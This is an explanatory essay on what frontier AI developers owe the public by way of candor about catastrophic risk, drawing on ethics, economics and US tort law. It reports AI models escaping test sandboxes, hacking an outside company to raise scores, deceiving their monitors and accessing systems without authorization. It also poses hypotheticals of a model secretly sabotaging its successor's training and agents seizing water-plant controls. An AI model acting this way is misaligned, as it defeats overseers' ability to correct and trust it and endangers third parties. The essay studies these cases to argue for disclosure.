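# What AI companies owe the public by way of candor about catastrophic risk

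## What do AI companies know about catastrophic risk that outsiders do not?

A handful of companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The leaders of several of them have said publicly that the technology could kill enormous numbers of people, or even cause human extinction, and they continue to build it. The companies also know a good deal about their own systems that outsiders cannot check. Whether this gives the companies a duty to disclose what they know, and how far such a duty would extend, is an open question in ethics and law.

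Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The best known are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind. Their competitors include Meta, xAI and Chinese firms such as Zhipu, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. Training is the long computation in which a model acquires its abilities from data and from trial and error. Engineers do not program those abilities directly, so even a model's developers have to test it to find out what it can do.

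The leaders' most famous warning is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Executives from Microsoft also signed, but Meta's leaders did not, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The statement gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, and the signatories disclosed nothing about their own systems by signing it. Amodei has separately put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s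 S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

### The dangers in question

Catastrophic risk here means a chance of harm on the scale of mass casualties or worse, up to human extinction. Companies use roughly similar definitions, though the wording differs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Fraud, biased decisions and lost jobs don't count as catastrophic risks, however serious they are.

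One feared route to catastrophe is misuse, in which a person uses a model to cause harm. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Automated cyberattacks and help with biological weapons were among the threats the policies covered most often. The scarcity of expertise has been a protection. Anthropic's policy partly concerns models that would let someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon.

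The other route is loss of control, in which a model acts against its makers' intentions. Researchers call a model with such tendencies misaligned. A model can become misaligned without malice, because training rewards high scores and the method that scores highest may be one that nobody wanted. Anthropic expects this danger to arise mostly inside AI companies in the near term. Models there already write code and do research, so a misaligned one could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence that staff use to judge whether it is safe. METR also found many companies watching for AI that automates AI research, which could bring on all the other dangers faster than anyone had prepared for.

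### What a company can see

AI companies know more about their systems than the people exposed to those systems can find out. This gap is called an epistemic asymmetry, and it also exists between doctors and patients and between airlines and passengers. In AI, it begins with the models themselves, because developers use some of them only in-house. Using a model inside the company that built it is called internal deployment, whether or not the public ever gets access to the model.

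In August 2026 the public learned that Anthropic was running a model stronger than any it had released. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for that month identified it only as Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff used it "heavily" for coding and other work and that the company had no plans to release it. On 449 problems drawn from Anthropic's own research, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, its released flagship. The company estimated that a system able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85%. These figures appear in a Chinese business report by 吕 (2026), *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*. Outsiders cannot check the scores because they have neither the problems nor the model.

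Test results raise a similar difficulty even for models on sale. Anthropic disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing, in 1.5% of runs of one experiment. It added that the experiment was adversarial and that the model could not solve the task without escaping. Mills (2026) pointed out in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs, so a small percentage can still mean many episodes. Outsiders would want to read the transcripts to judge the 1.5% figure properly.

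AI companies do not know the true level of risk themselves, and they can be nearly as uncertain about it as outsiders. Anthropic reported in August that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. But a company is the first to know when its tests have stopped working, and outsiders find out only if it tells them.

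AI companies can also know about incidents that outsiders do not. During a cybersecurity test in 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) coordinated through a message board and hacked Hugging Face, an outside AI company, to improve their results. Anthropic had incidents too. The earliest occurred in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to the company from the office of US Representative Casar. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review.

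By September, Mills reported, the two companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes, many of them not yet public. The count includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke bad behavior, and most of the episodes had caused no known harm. Some outsiders have much more access than the public does. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) recounted that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, logged 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in cybersecurity tests.

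Safeguards can also fail without outsiders noticing. Anthropic's August report disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 an internal setting had switched off the filter that stops models from producing dangerous biological information for about 50,000 outside contractors. The Next Web covered the disclosure in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. According to 吕, the fault lasted eleven months because the same setting had also switched off the logging, so ordinary monitoring could not detect it. A later review found no evidence of misuse. It is hard to see how anyone outside Anthropic would have discovered the lapse if the company had not disclosed it.

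Most of these examples are Anthropic's, partly because it publishes its failures. A company that doesn't publish its failures will seem to have none.

### What the staff think

Employees' opinions are also evidence, since employees see the models, the tests and the incidents together. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted one researcher: "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". A few people resigned over the risks that autumn.

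*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November 2026, gave the fullest account, drawing on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Those models were far more powerful than the public ones, and in internal tests they had proved difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. Some had hidden their reasoning or given their monitors a false version of it. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

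An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work. In these replies, neither spokesperson denied that staff had such doubts.

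The report is imperfect evidence because its sources were anonymous, people who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues, and "many" is imprecise. But two dozen is a lot of sources for a story of this kind. The proposal to keep models internal also matters because researchers, journalists and ordinary users can probe a released model and publish what they find. If companies never release their strongest models, outsiders lose that check and depend on what the companies choose to report.

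### Where companies speak

Frontier developers do report a fair amount, through several channels that differ in how much they contain and who can test it.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The first appeared in September 2023, and METR counted twelve companies with one by December 2025. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches its "High" threshold, and even during development for one that reaches "Critical". In August 2026 OpenAI introduced new safety practices after finding that its upcoming Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Within weeks it announced that Astra had reached the critical threshold and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest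 cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

A company can also rewrite its framework. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. It dropped that commitment in 2026, arguing that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace of development.

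A system card is the document a company publishes with a model to report its tests, limits and safeguards. A single word in it can change the level of risk reported. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the card for its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models because the summary gave the alignment risk as "low" while the body gave it as "very low" (Anthropic, 2026). Companies normally publish a system card when they release a model, so a model that stays in-house may never get one.

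A risk report fills part of that gap. In it, a company gives its own assessment, with supporting arguments, of how much danger its current models pose, including some that it has not released. Anthropic published its first *Risk Report* in February 2026 and promises a new one every three to six months. The company may redact passages to comply with the law, withhold dangerous details, or protect trade secrets or privacy, but it promises to note each redaction.

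Outside reviewers have read some of this material, and they do not always agree with it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, whose reviewers had seen unpublished material, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact that review, and redacted nothing. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi read the same 186 pages and was moderately reassured, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it", an assumption that readers outside the company can hardly avoid.

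Executives also speak in essays, interviews and posts, which reach far more people but give far less detail. Amodei warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months AI could direct a swarm of agents capable of taking over the entire internet, as Ortutay (2026) recalled in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. In testimony to a legislature and written answers to its members, the questioner picks the subject instead. Anthropic gave the dates in the Casar letter in answer to such questions.

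Securities filings are the newest channel for this kind of warning. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first disclose the risks to investors, and Anthropic did so on 26 October 2026. By Ortutay's count, 93 of the filing's 335 pages cover risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's earlier filing. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during tests, as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has passed judgment on the accuracy or adequacy of the contents.

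### Four ways to handle a fact

Suppose a company runs a new model 400 times in a sealed test environment, and the model breaks out twice. A journalist then asks the company whether the model is under control.

Suppose a journalist asks whether a company's new model has ever escaped its test environment, and the company knows it has escaped twice. If the spokesperson says it never has, that is lying, which means asserting something one believes to be false. Suppose the spokesperson instead says that an outside laboratory ran the same test and saw no escapes. This is true, but the laboratory had an earlier, weaker version, and the journalist goes away believing that the new model has never escaped. That is misleading, which means creating a false belief without lying, even by saying something true. If the company declines to comment and publishes nothing, it is withholding. Candor means telling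 people what they need to know to judge a risk without waiting for them to ask. A candid company would have disclosed both escapes publicly before the journalist called, along with what the model did once it was out and what the engineers still could not explain.

Withholding information can mislead people. If the company had published a long report on every other test of the same model, readers would reasonably assume the report was complete, so leaving out the escapes would mislead them.

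How much candor requires a company to disclose may also depend on the audience. Members of the public bear the risk, and would want to know that the model got out and whether it could happen again. A regulator, who may have the power to order changes and can keep information confidential, would want the full logs. An investor would want to know what the escapes might cost. An exact account of how the model got out would be most useful to rival developers, whose own models may have the same flaw, and to anyone who wants to cause another escape.

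## Why would knowing more than others create a duty to tell them?

In the third book of *De Officiis* (*On Duties*), written in 44 BC, the Roman statesman Cicero describes a merchant who sails from Alexandria to Rhodes with a cargo of grain. The island is short of food, and grain is selling at enormous prices. The merchant has passed other grain ships bound for the same harbor, but the Rhodians don't know they are coming. He can tell them, which will lower the price, or say nothing and sell his grain at the high price. Cicero makes him an honest man who would speak up if he thought silence was wrong, but who isn't sure that it is.

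Cicero gave the two sides of the question to two Stoic philosophers, Diogenes of Babylon and his pupil Antipater. Antipater thinks a buyer should know everything the seller knows. He argues that people are born into a fellowship in which each person's interest is also the common interest, so nobody should hide from hungry people that more food is coming. Diogenes replies that not revealing something is different from concealing it. He isn't concealing the nature of the gods from Antipater by not telling him about it, though that knowledge would be worth more to him than the price of wheat. Diogenes thinks a seller must declare the defects the law requires him to declare and must not misrepresent anything, but may otherwise get the best price he can. He adds that if fellowship obliges people to hand over whatever would benefit others, then nobody owns anything, and the merchant should give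 away the grain as well.

Cicero sided with Antipater, but on narrower grounds. He thought silence becomes concealment when someone tries, for his own profit, to keep others from learning something they would benefit from knowing. That definition still covers much ordinary trade, as he more or less admitted.

His other example is closer to AI. A man sells a house he knows is unhealthy, full of vermin and liable to collapse. Antipater compares his silence to refusing to direct a lost traveler, which the Athenians punished with a public curse. Diogenes answers that nobody forced the buyer to buy, and that an auctioneer who shouted "unsanitary house for sale" would be ridiculous. This defense relies on the buyer's freedom to inspect the house and walk away. It does not address the neighbors on whom the house might fall, and most of the people a frontier developer could endanger are in the neighbors'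 position.

### Four answers to Diogenes

Diogenes is right that information's usefulness to someone cannot by itself create a duty to tell them. The duty also depends on some fact about the person who knows or the person who doesn't.

One possible reason is that people are entitled to decide which dangers they run, and they can't decide about a danger they have never heard of. On this view, whoever exposes them to it must tell them first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes how medicine adopted this reasoning during the 20th century, replacing the assumption that the doctor knows best. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments on human beings, made a research subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential".

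The mathematician Häggström (2025) applied this idea to AI in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, using the analogy of a taxi ride. A drawbridge has begun to lift, and the driver asks a passenger and two family members whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström thought that Sam Altman of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release the model GPT-5, had an even greater obligation to show restraint than the driver, because eight billion lives were at stake, nobody had a reliable estimate of the risk, and Altman had asked few or none of those people for permission.

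But informed consent is hard to extend from a taxi's passengers to everyone on Earth. Hansson (2006), in *Informed Consent Out of Context*, argued that attempts to apply the medical idea to engineering and business had failed. If everyone affected has a veto, one person can stop any large project. If they don't, some people bear a risk they never agreed to, which Hansson would not count as informed consent. Häggström accepts this and asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In August 2025 he thought neither condition was met. On his view, people need the information mainly as voters, so the argument from choice becomes partly an argument about democracy.

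The duty might instead come from having created the danger. A hiker who notices a hole in the path does well to mention it, but the person who dug it has to put up a sign. A flat right not to be put at risk would be unworkable, because almost everything people do puts others at some risk. Hayenhjelm and Wolff (2012), in *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions*, call this the problem of paralysis. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, agrees, but denies that this makes imposing risks on others generally acceptable. Hansson and Peterson hold that an organization may sometimes impose a risk, but then has what they call residual obligations to compensate the people exposed, communicate with them, improve its safety, search for knowledge and have an appropriate attitude.

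Experts place much of the responsibility for AI risk on its makers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, compares AI to aviation and medicines, where the public is most vulnerable and manufacturers and regulators are mainly responsible for prevention. In ratings that *Unmitigated?* (2026) reproduces, experts gave specialized AI developers "primary" responsibility for the risk of weapons and cyberattacks.

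Dependence and trust can create a duty to tell even for someone who did not make the danger. If one party has facts that another cannot find out, and has invited the other to rely on it, keeping quiet takes advantage of that reliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) confirms that AI developers have facts the public cannot find out. Developers know what safety problems arose during development and how their models did on internal tests, and they leave much of this undisclosed. They invite reliance whenever they assure the public that they test for dangerous abilities and will act on what they find.

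Finally, citizens may need the facts to govern themselves. *The Right to AI* (2025) adopts the premise from democratic theory that decisions affecting the public should include input from the people affected. Uninformed input is of little use, and private companies have much of the information. But many firms know things that would help a legislator, and few people think they must publish them all, so the argument needs a limit. It is natural to limit the duty to risks of catastrophic scale, since few questions are more clearly public than whether to risk extinction.

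### One alarming test result

These grounds often require the same disclosures, but they can differ on who must be told and how much. Suppose a developer's engineers use a new model in-house, and the developer has not decided whether to sell it. The engineers have the model work on training its successor. In 6 of 200 trials, it secretly alters the training data so that the successor will resist correction, then erases the record. The engineers retrain the model and the behavior stops. Two of the four people who worked on the problem suspect that the model has only learned to recognize the trials. Last year the developer's chief executive promised to publish any sign of a model working against its makers.

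If the duty to tell rests on respect for people's choices, the company must tell everyone whom the successor could endanger, possibly the whole world, before training continues. Those people don't need the logs, but they do need roughly what a patient needs before an operation, including what happened, how bad it could get, how sure anyone is and what the alternatives are.

A company that owes disclosure because it created the danger should first tell those who can reduce it, such as outside testers or a regulator with the power to stop the training. They need the logs. Ordinary people can do little with a warning, so the company can tell them later and in less detail. This duty also shrinks as the danger does, so a company that deletes the model and abandons its successor has little left to report.

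A duty based on trust is owed to fewer people, but it requires more. Those who believed the chief executive's promise have a clear claim on the company, which has to correct whatever they now wrongly believe. Announcing that it found and fixed a problem would not be enough, because two of its engineers doubt the fix. A company that had never promised anything would owe less on this ground, which is awkward because it rewards firms for keeping quiet from the start.

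Voters and legislators need to know that a model tampered with its successor and that the company may be unable to detect it if it happens again. They need to know before they next decide on AI legislation, which may be after the next training run. They still need to know if the company deletes the model, because the episode is evidence about how such systems behave. A woman in Kenya would die in a global catastrophe like everyone else, but she has no vote in the country that regulates the company. The company owes her less than it owes a Californian if its duty rests on self-government, but the same if its duty rests on choice.

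A company could meet most of these demands by publishing a short account and giving a full record to a body that can keep it confidential. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends this kind of combination. None of the four grounds requires a company to publish instructions for repeating the tampering.

### Can a company keep what it paid to learn?

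Kronman's *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts* (1978) gave Diogenes's appeal to property its best modern defense. His main example was *Laidlaw v. Organ*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1817. Organ was negotiating to buy tobacco when he learned, before the seller did, that the War of 1812 was over. Peace reopened foreign markets and raised the price by 30 to 50 percent. The seller asked Organ whether he had heard any news. Organ evidently did not answer, and the sale went through. The Court held that he had no duty to share what he knew.

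Kronman argued on economic grounds that people make the effort to find things out because they expect to profit from it. Letting them trade on what they know without revealing it works like a property right in the information. A duty to disclose takes away the profit, so they search less, and the other side searches less too because it can rely on being told. None of this applies to information that someone comes across by chance, so in principle the duty to disclose covers only that kind of information.

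Under the rule Kronman suggested, the merchant of Rhodes may keep quiet about the other ships, though he may not lie, even though he saw them from his own deck and so would seem to have to speak. Kronman suggested a single rule for each type of information because it is expensive for courts to work out how each person learned each fact, and market news usually comes from deliberate searching. Verkerke (2014), who reprints the argument in a casebook, includes Kronman's footnote saying that it would have been fraud for Organ to deny having heard any news, and that even silence may have been fraud once the seller had asked.

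Companies get alarming test results by choosing to run tests, and disclosure rules can affect that choice. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyzes how these rules change the incentive to test. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a firm will earn $20 million if tests show that its product is harmless and $4 million if they show that it is dangerous, with even odds. If the law makes firms publish all their results, customers assume that an untested product is of average danger, and it earns $10 million. Testing then raises expected earnings by only $2 million, to $12 million, so a firm whose tests cost $4 million won't run them. If firms may hide bad results, customers suspect that a silent firm is doing so, and it earns $8 million. A firm that tests then earns $20 million if the result is good and $8 million if it hides a bad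 one, an average of $14 million. Testing now raises expected earnings by $6 million, which is more than it costs, so the firm tests.

Polinsky and Shavell concluded that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can leave society better off. This is a serious objection to a simple duty to disclose, but it is weaker for catastrophic risk than for consumer goods. In their model, letting firms keep quiet helps because firms then discover and announce more good news, but with catastrophic risk, people most need the bad news. The model also covers only customers, who can decline to buy. And Polinsky and Shavell call mandatory disclosure "obviously superior" for information that a firm already has, as the developer in the example does.

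The remaining worry is that a duty to disclose could discourage companies from running new tests. Perfect government control of testing would remove this worry, but regulators seldom know enough to achieve it. US rules, for example, require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but no one heavier. Companies therefore need a duty to look for risks as well as a duty to disclose them, and Hansson and Peterson's list already includes the search for knowledge. Those who report may also need some protection. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbors, because without them companies may have strong reasons to suppress what they find.

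Some courts have also required sellers to disclose hidden dangers. In Obde v. Schlemeyer, a 1960 Washington State case that Verkerke sets next to Kronman's argument, the owners of an apartment house had found termites and hired a specialist. He treated most of the building but warned that he could guarantee nothing unless they tore up the floor of the basement apartment. They decided against the expense and sold the building within months. The buyers never asked about termites, and the repairs had hidden the damage. The court held that the sellers should have told them anyway, since termites can bring down a building and a reasonable inspection would not have found them. The sellers had to disclose what they knew even though they had paid for part of that knowledge. A developer that may or may not have fixed a dangerous model is in much the same position.

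The legal theorist Kim Lane Scheppele offered a reason for such rulings in her book *Legal Secrets*, which *Uncovering the Secrets of the Common Law* reviews. She imagined people choosing the rules in advance, without knowing which side of a secret they would be on. They would protect everyone from catastrophic losses caused by secrets and require disclosure of "deep" secrets, which the other person does not even suspect. Few people in that position would accept Kronman's efficiency argument, because they would be risking ruin in return for better market research.

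### Uncertain, familiar or useless warnings

A company can know more than the public even if it doesn't know what its own result means. In the example, the company knows that the model tampered with the data six times and that its engineers disagree about how to interpret it. The company may object that a false alarm could frighten people for nothing. But the merchant of Rhodes was also uncertain, because he could not be sure that the other ships would reach the harbor.

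Doubt can be among the most important things to report. Häggström recalls the Manhattan Project physicists who studied whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable", and the first test went ahead without the people at risk knowing the question had been raised. In 2023, OpenAI similarly wrote that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources, and that further research was needed. OpenAI published that assessment, which shows that a company can disclose its doubts. The objection does justify a threshold for disclosure, since a company that announced every odd test run would make the important ones harder to notice.

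Another objection is that the chief executives themselves have already warned the public. Cicero describes a similar defense. Marcus Gratidianus sold a house back to the man he had bought it from without mentioning a legal encumbrance on it, and his lawyer argued that he had no need to declare what the buyer already knew. Cicero doesn't report the verdict. The argument is a good one when the buyer knows the specific fact at issue, but someone who heard in 2023 that AI might cause extinction does not know from that warning whether a particular model sabotaged its successor last month.

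Telling people about a risk may help reduce it even if they cannot refuse it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) grants that the people whom AI harms are not the ones who can prevent the harm, but argues that disclosure puts pressure on those who can. Once US mining companies had to include their safety records in financial filings, fewer people were injured in their mines. AI providers likewise reduced the error gaps in their systems after an outside audit exposed them. Those failures were frequent enough for outsiders to count and see whether they became rarer. Nobody can do that with extinctions, so the comparison works better for near misses such as the tampered data. Disclosure can also be justified even if it doesn't reduce the risk. Doctors tell patients about untreatable illnesses because the patients may want to decide how to live with the news.

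### Can disclosure make the risk permissible?

If a taxi driver announces that he is going to jump a gap in the bridge and then accelerates, he has been candid, but his passengers haven't agreed to the risk. Disclosure can be enough when people can leave without too much difficulty and the danger falls only on those who stay. An adult who reads about the risks of skydiving and jumps anyway has little to complain about. People can't opt out of a global catastrophe in this way.

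Disclosure is at best one of several conditions for morally imposing a risk of that kind. Communication is only one of Hansson and Peterson's five obligations, and they regard conscientiously meeting such obligations as an essential part of what makes imposing a risk moral. Collective consent is another plausible condition. It depends on candor, but candor doesn't guarantee its fairness, because an informed majority could still vote to gamble with the lives of children, foreigners and everyone who voted no.

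The size of the risk matters too. Häggström would not object to a model with a one in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of ending civilization. At one in a million, the expected number of deaths is already 8,000, although he is wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction, because AI might save humanity from other threats. Häggström warns that the risks accumulate if each new model is allowed its own 2% risk, and by the 35th release humanity would more likely than not be extinct.

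The experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* put five of 24 AI risks above a 10% chance of catastrophic harm, even if companies and governments adopted cost-effective safeguards. Bias may have inflated their estimates, but a 10% chance over five years would be intolerable under many frameworks for governing risk. If there is such a limit, a company cannot make a risk above it permissible by being honest about the risk.

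An AI company determined to take a catastrophic risk would still have to be honest about it. It should tell the people it is endangering while they still have time to avoid the danger.

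## Does the legal duty to warn fit catastrophic AI risk?

American law already requires manufacturers to warn people about dangers while there is time to avoid them. If someone is hurt by a hazardous product sold without an adequate warning, they can sue the company for failure to warn. This is mostly state law, and the details vary. California's version matters most for AI because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are all headquartered there.

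### What an injured person has to prove

A failure-to-warn claim depends on what the manufacturer knew or should have known. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), a standard jury instruction, the plaintiff must show that the risk was known, or knowable from generally accepted science, at the time of sale. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (Justice Panelli, 1991), the court held that an asbestos manufacturer could defend itself with evidence that nobody could have known of the risk. But this defense is narrow, because a federal court quoted in Alexi's *What is the current state of the law* held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert who keeps up with new discoveries in the field.

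A developer that has seen an alarming test result knows about the risk. It is harder to decide whether a developer could have known about a danger that nobody has tested for. Researchers still disagree about whether a model that deceives its monitors in a test would do so elsewhere. A developer could argue that a disputed risk is not yet knowable, but that argument would sound weak if its own staff had been worried about the risk.

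The warning must also be adequate, and a well-worded warning in the wrong place may not be. In *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway*, a 2012 federal case in New Hampshire, a man was seriously injured when he fell off the back of a golf car at a racetrack. The manufacturer, Textron, had warned against riding there, but only on a dashboard decal, which would not warn someone on the back. System cards have a similar drawback, since few of the people at risk will read one. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, the law professors Henderson and Twerski would require plaintiffs to propose a better warning than the one they got. Although that is easy for a golf car, it is very hard when the danger is a small, disputed chance of mass death.

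Plaintiffs must also prove causation. California jurors must find that the failure to warn was a "substantial factor" in the harm, under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1222. Negligence* (2003). ALFA International's *Are My Warnings Enough?* (2022) counts sixteen states that expressly recognize a presumption that people would have heeded a proper warning. That presumption suits a passenger who could have sat inside the golf car. But suppose a terrorist makes a pathogen with a model that the developer knew could help. The victims would have to show that a public warning would have kept them from catching the disease, or perhaps that it would have moved a legislature to act in time. Most courts would probably find that too speculative.

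The law protects people who never bought the product. Jenks had neither bought nor rented the golf car. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the California Supreme Court allowed people in an oncoming car to sue the manufacturer of the defective car that hit them. It reasoned that bystanders deserve at least as much protection as buyers, who can inspect a product before buying it. Diogenes's defense, that nobody forced the buyer to buy, would not work against bystanders.

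### A danger discovered after release

Manufacturers sometimes learn of a danger only after they have sold the product. In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*, quoted in Riker Danzig's *After The Sale*, New Jersey's Supreme Court held that they may then have to take reasonable steps to notify buyers. Companies dread this duty because it has no obvious end, and commentators quoted by Law Journal Newsletters (2003) called it a "monster duty".

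The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, tried to define its limits in 1998 in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. A Restatement is not binding, but courts often adopt its rules. Section 10 makes a seller liable for failing to warn after a sale if a reasonable seller would have done so, which requires four conditions:

1. The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk to people or property.
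2. The seller can identify those who might receive a warning, and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
3. A warning can reach those people effectively, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

Suppose a developer releases a model in January after finding no unusual danger. In June its testers build replicas of the control systems at eight city waterworks, and a team of agents running on the model takes over the chemical feeds in three of the replicas. The developer now knows of a risk. It could dispute that the risk is substantial, because real plants may be better defended than replicas, but successful attacks on three of the eight systems are hard to dismiss.

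The developer can list the water utilities and the firms that make their control systems, even if it cannot list everyone who drinks the water. It might object that the utilities already know about the risk because its chief executive has talked about AI and cyberattacks for years. Textron tried a similar defense, pointing out that some racetrack employees knew that riding on the back was dangerous. The judge replied that the test is what a reasonable seller would assume, not what the victim actually knew.

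A utility could act on the warning by disconnecting its controls from the internet, whereas a household could do little except store water. The burden of sending a few hundred private messages is also tiny compared with the harm of a mass poisoning. A public announcement would be riskier because it would alert attackers too. So section 10's answer here, to warn the utilities first, is sensible.

The duty to warn works less well for loss of control. If the June tests had shown the model copying itself onto outside computers and resisting removal, hardly anyone except governments and other developers could have acted on the news.

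Unlike Textron, a developer that runs its model on its own computers can block the dangerous use or withdraw the model overnight, which would protect people better than any warning. A developer that has published its model's weights (the numbers that make the model work) cannot take them back, so its warnings matter more.

Section 10 applies only to sellers and distributors. A company that only uses a model in-house has not sold or distributed it, so on its face the section would not have required Anthropic to disclose anything about its unreleased Model 2. Ordinary negligence law might apply if such a model hurt someone, but it is a poor substitute for a duty to warn beforehand.

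Even for ordinary products, courts do not always find a duty to warn after the sale. The New Hampshire judge had no state precedent, but predicted that the state's supreme court would accept section 10, and let the golf-car plaintiffs present their evidence at trial. But in *Great N. Ins. Co. v. Honeywell Int'l, Inc.* (2018), the Minnesota Supreme Court decided that the maker of a ventilator's motor had no duty after the sale to warn users about a fire hazard.

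### Tarasoff and other people's crimes

A developer may also learn that one of its users is planning an attack. Discussing lawsuits against OpenAI, Colin Doyle, a professor at LMU Loyola Law School, said that American law generally disfavors holding a company responsible for other people's independent acts. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), in which Justice Tobriner wrote for four of the California Supreme Court's seven justices.

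According to the allegations that Tobriner set out, Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at a university hospital in Berkeley that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist had the campus police detain him, but they released him because he seemed rational, and the psychologist's superior ordered no further action. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later Poddar killed her. The court ruled that a therapist with good reason to think a patient seriously endangers an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person, such as by warning them or telling the police. Most states now have some version of this duty, as the law professor Lior noted in *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings* (2026).

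Lior thinks the reasoning could extend to AI companies but sees several difficulties. Predicting violence is hard even for clinicians, and a company with hundreds of millions of users would raise many false alarms. Users often threaten nobody in particular. A company might also monitor less to avoid learning anything that would create a duty. Lior therefore suggests a narrow duty that would begin only after a system has flagged a user and human staff have reviewed the case.

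OpenAI faces lawsuits over roughly that situation. In June 2025 its systems flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to one complaint, and the company closed the account without telling the police. Eight months later Van Rootselaar killed eight people and herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators wanted to alert the police and that the public relations side overruled them. OpenAI denies that public relations played any part, though Sam Altman has apologized for the failure to alert police (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). The province has also sued, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

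OpenAI has asked a California court to dismiss suits by victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, arguing that any case belongs in British Columbia, as Proctor reported in *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). In a case over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

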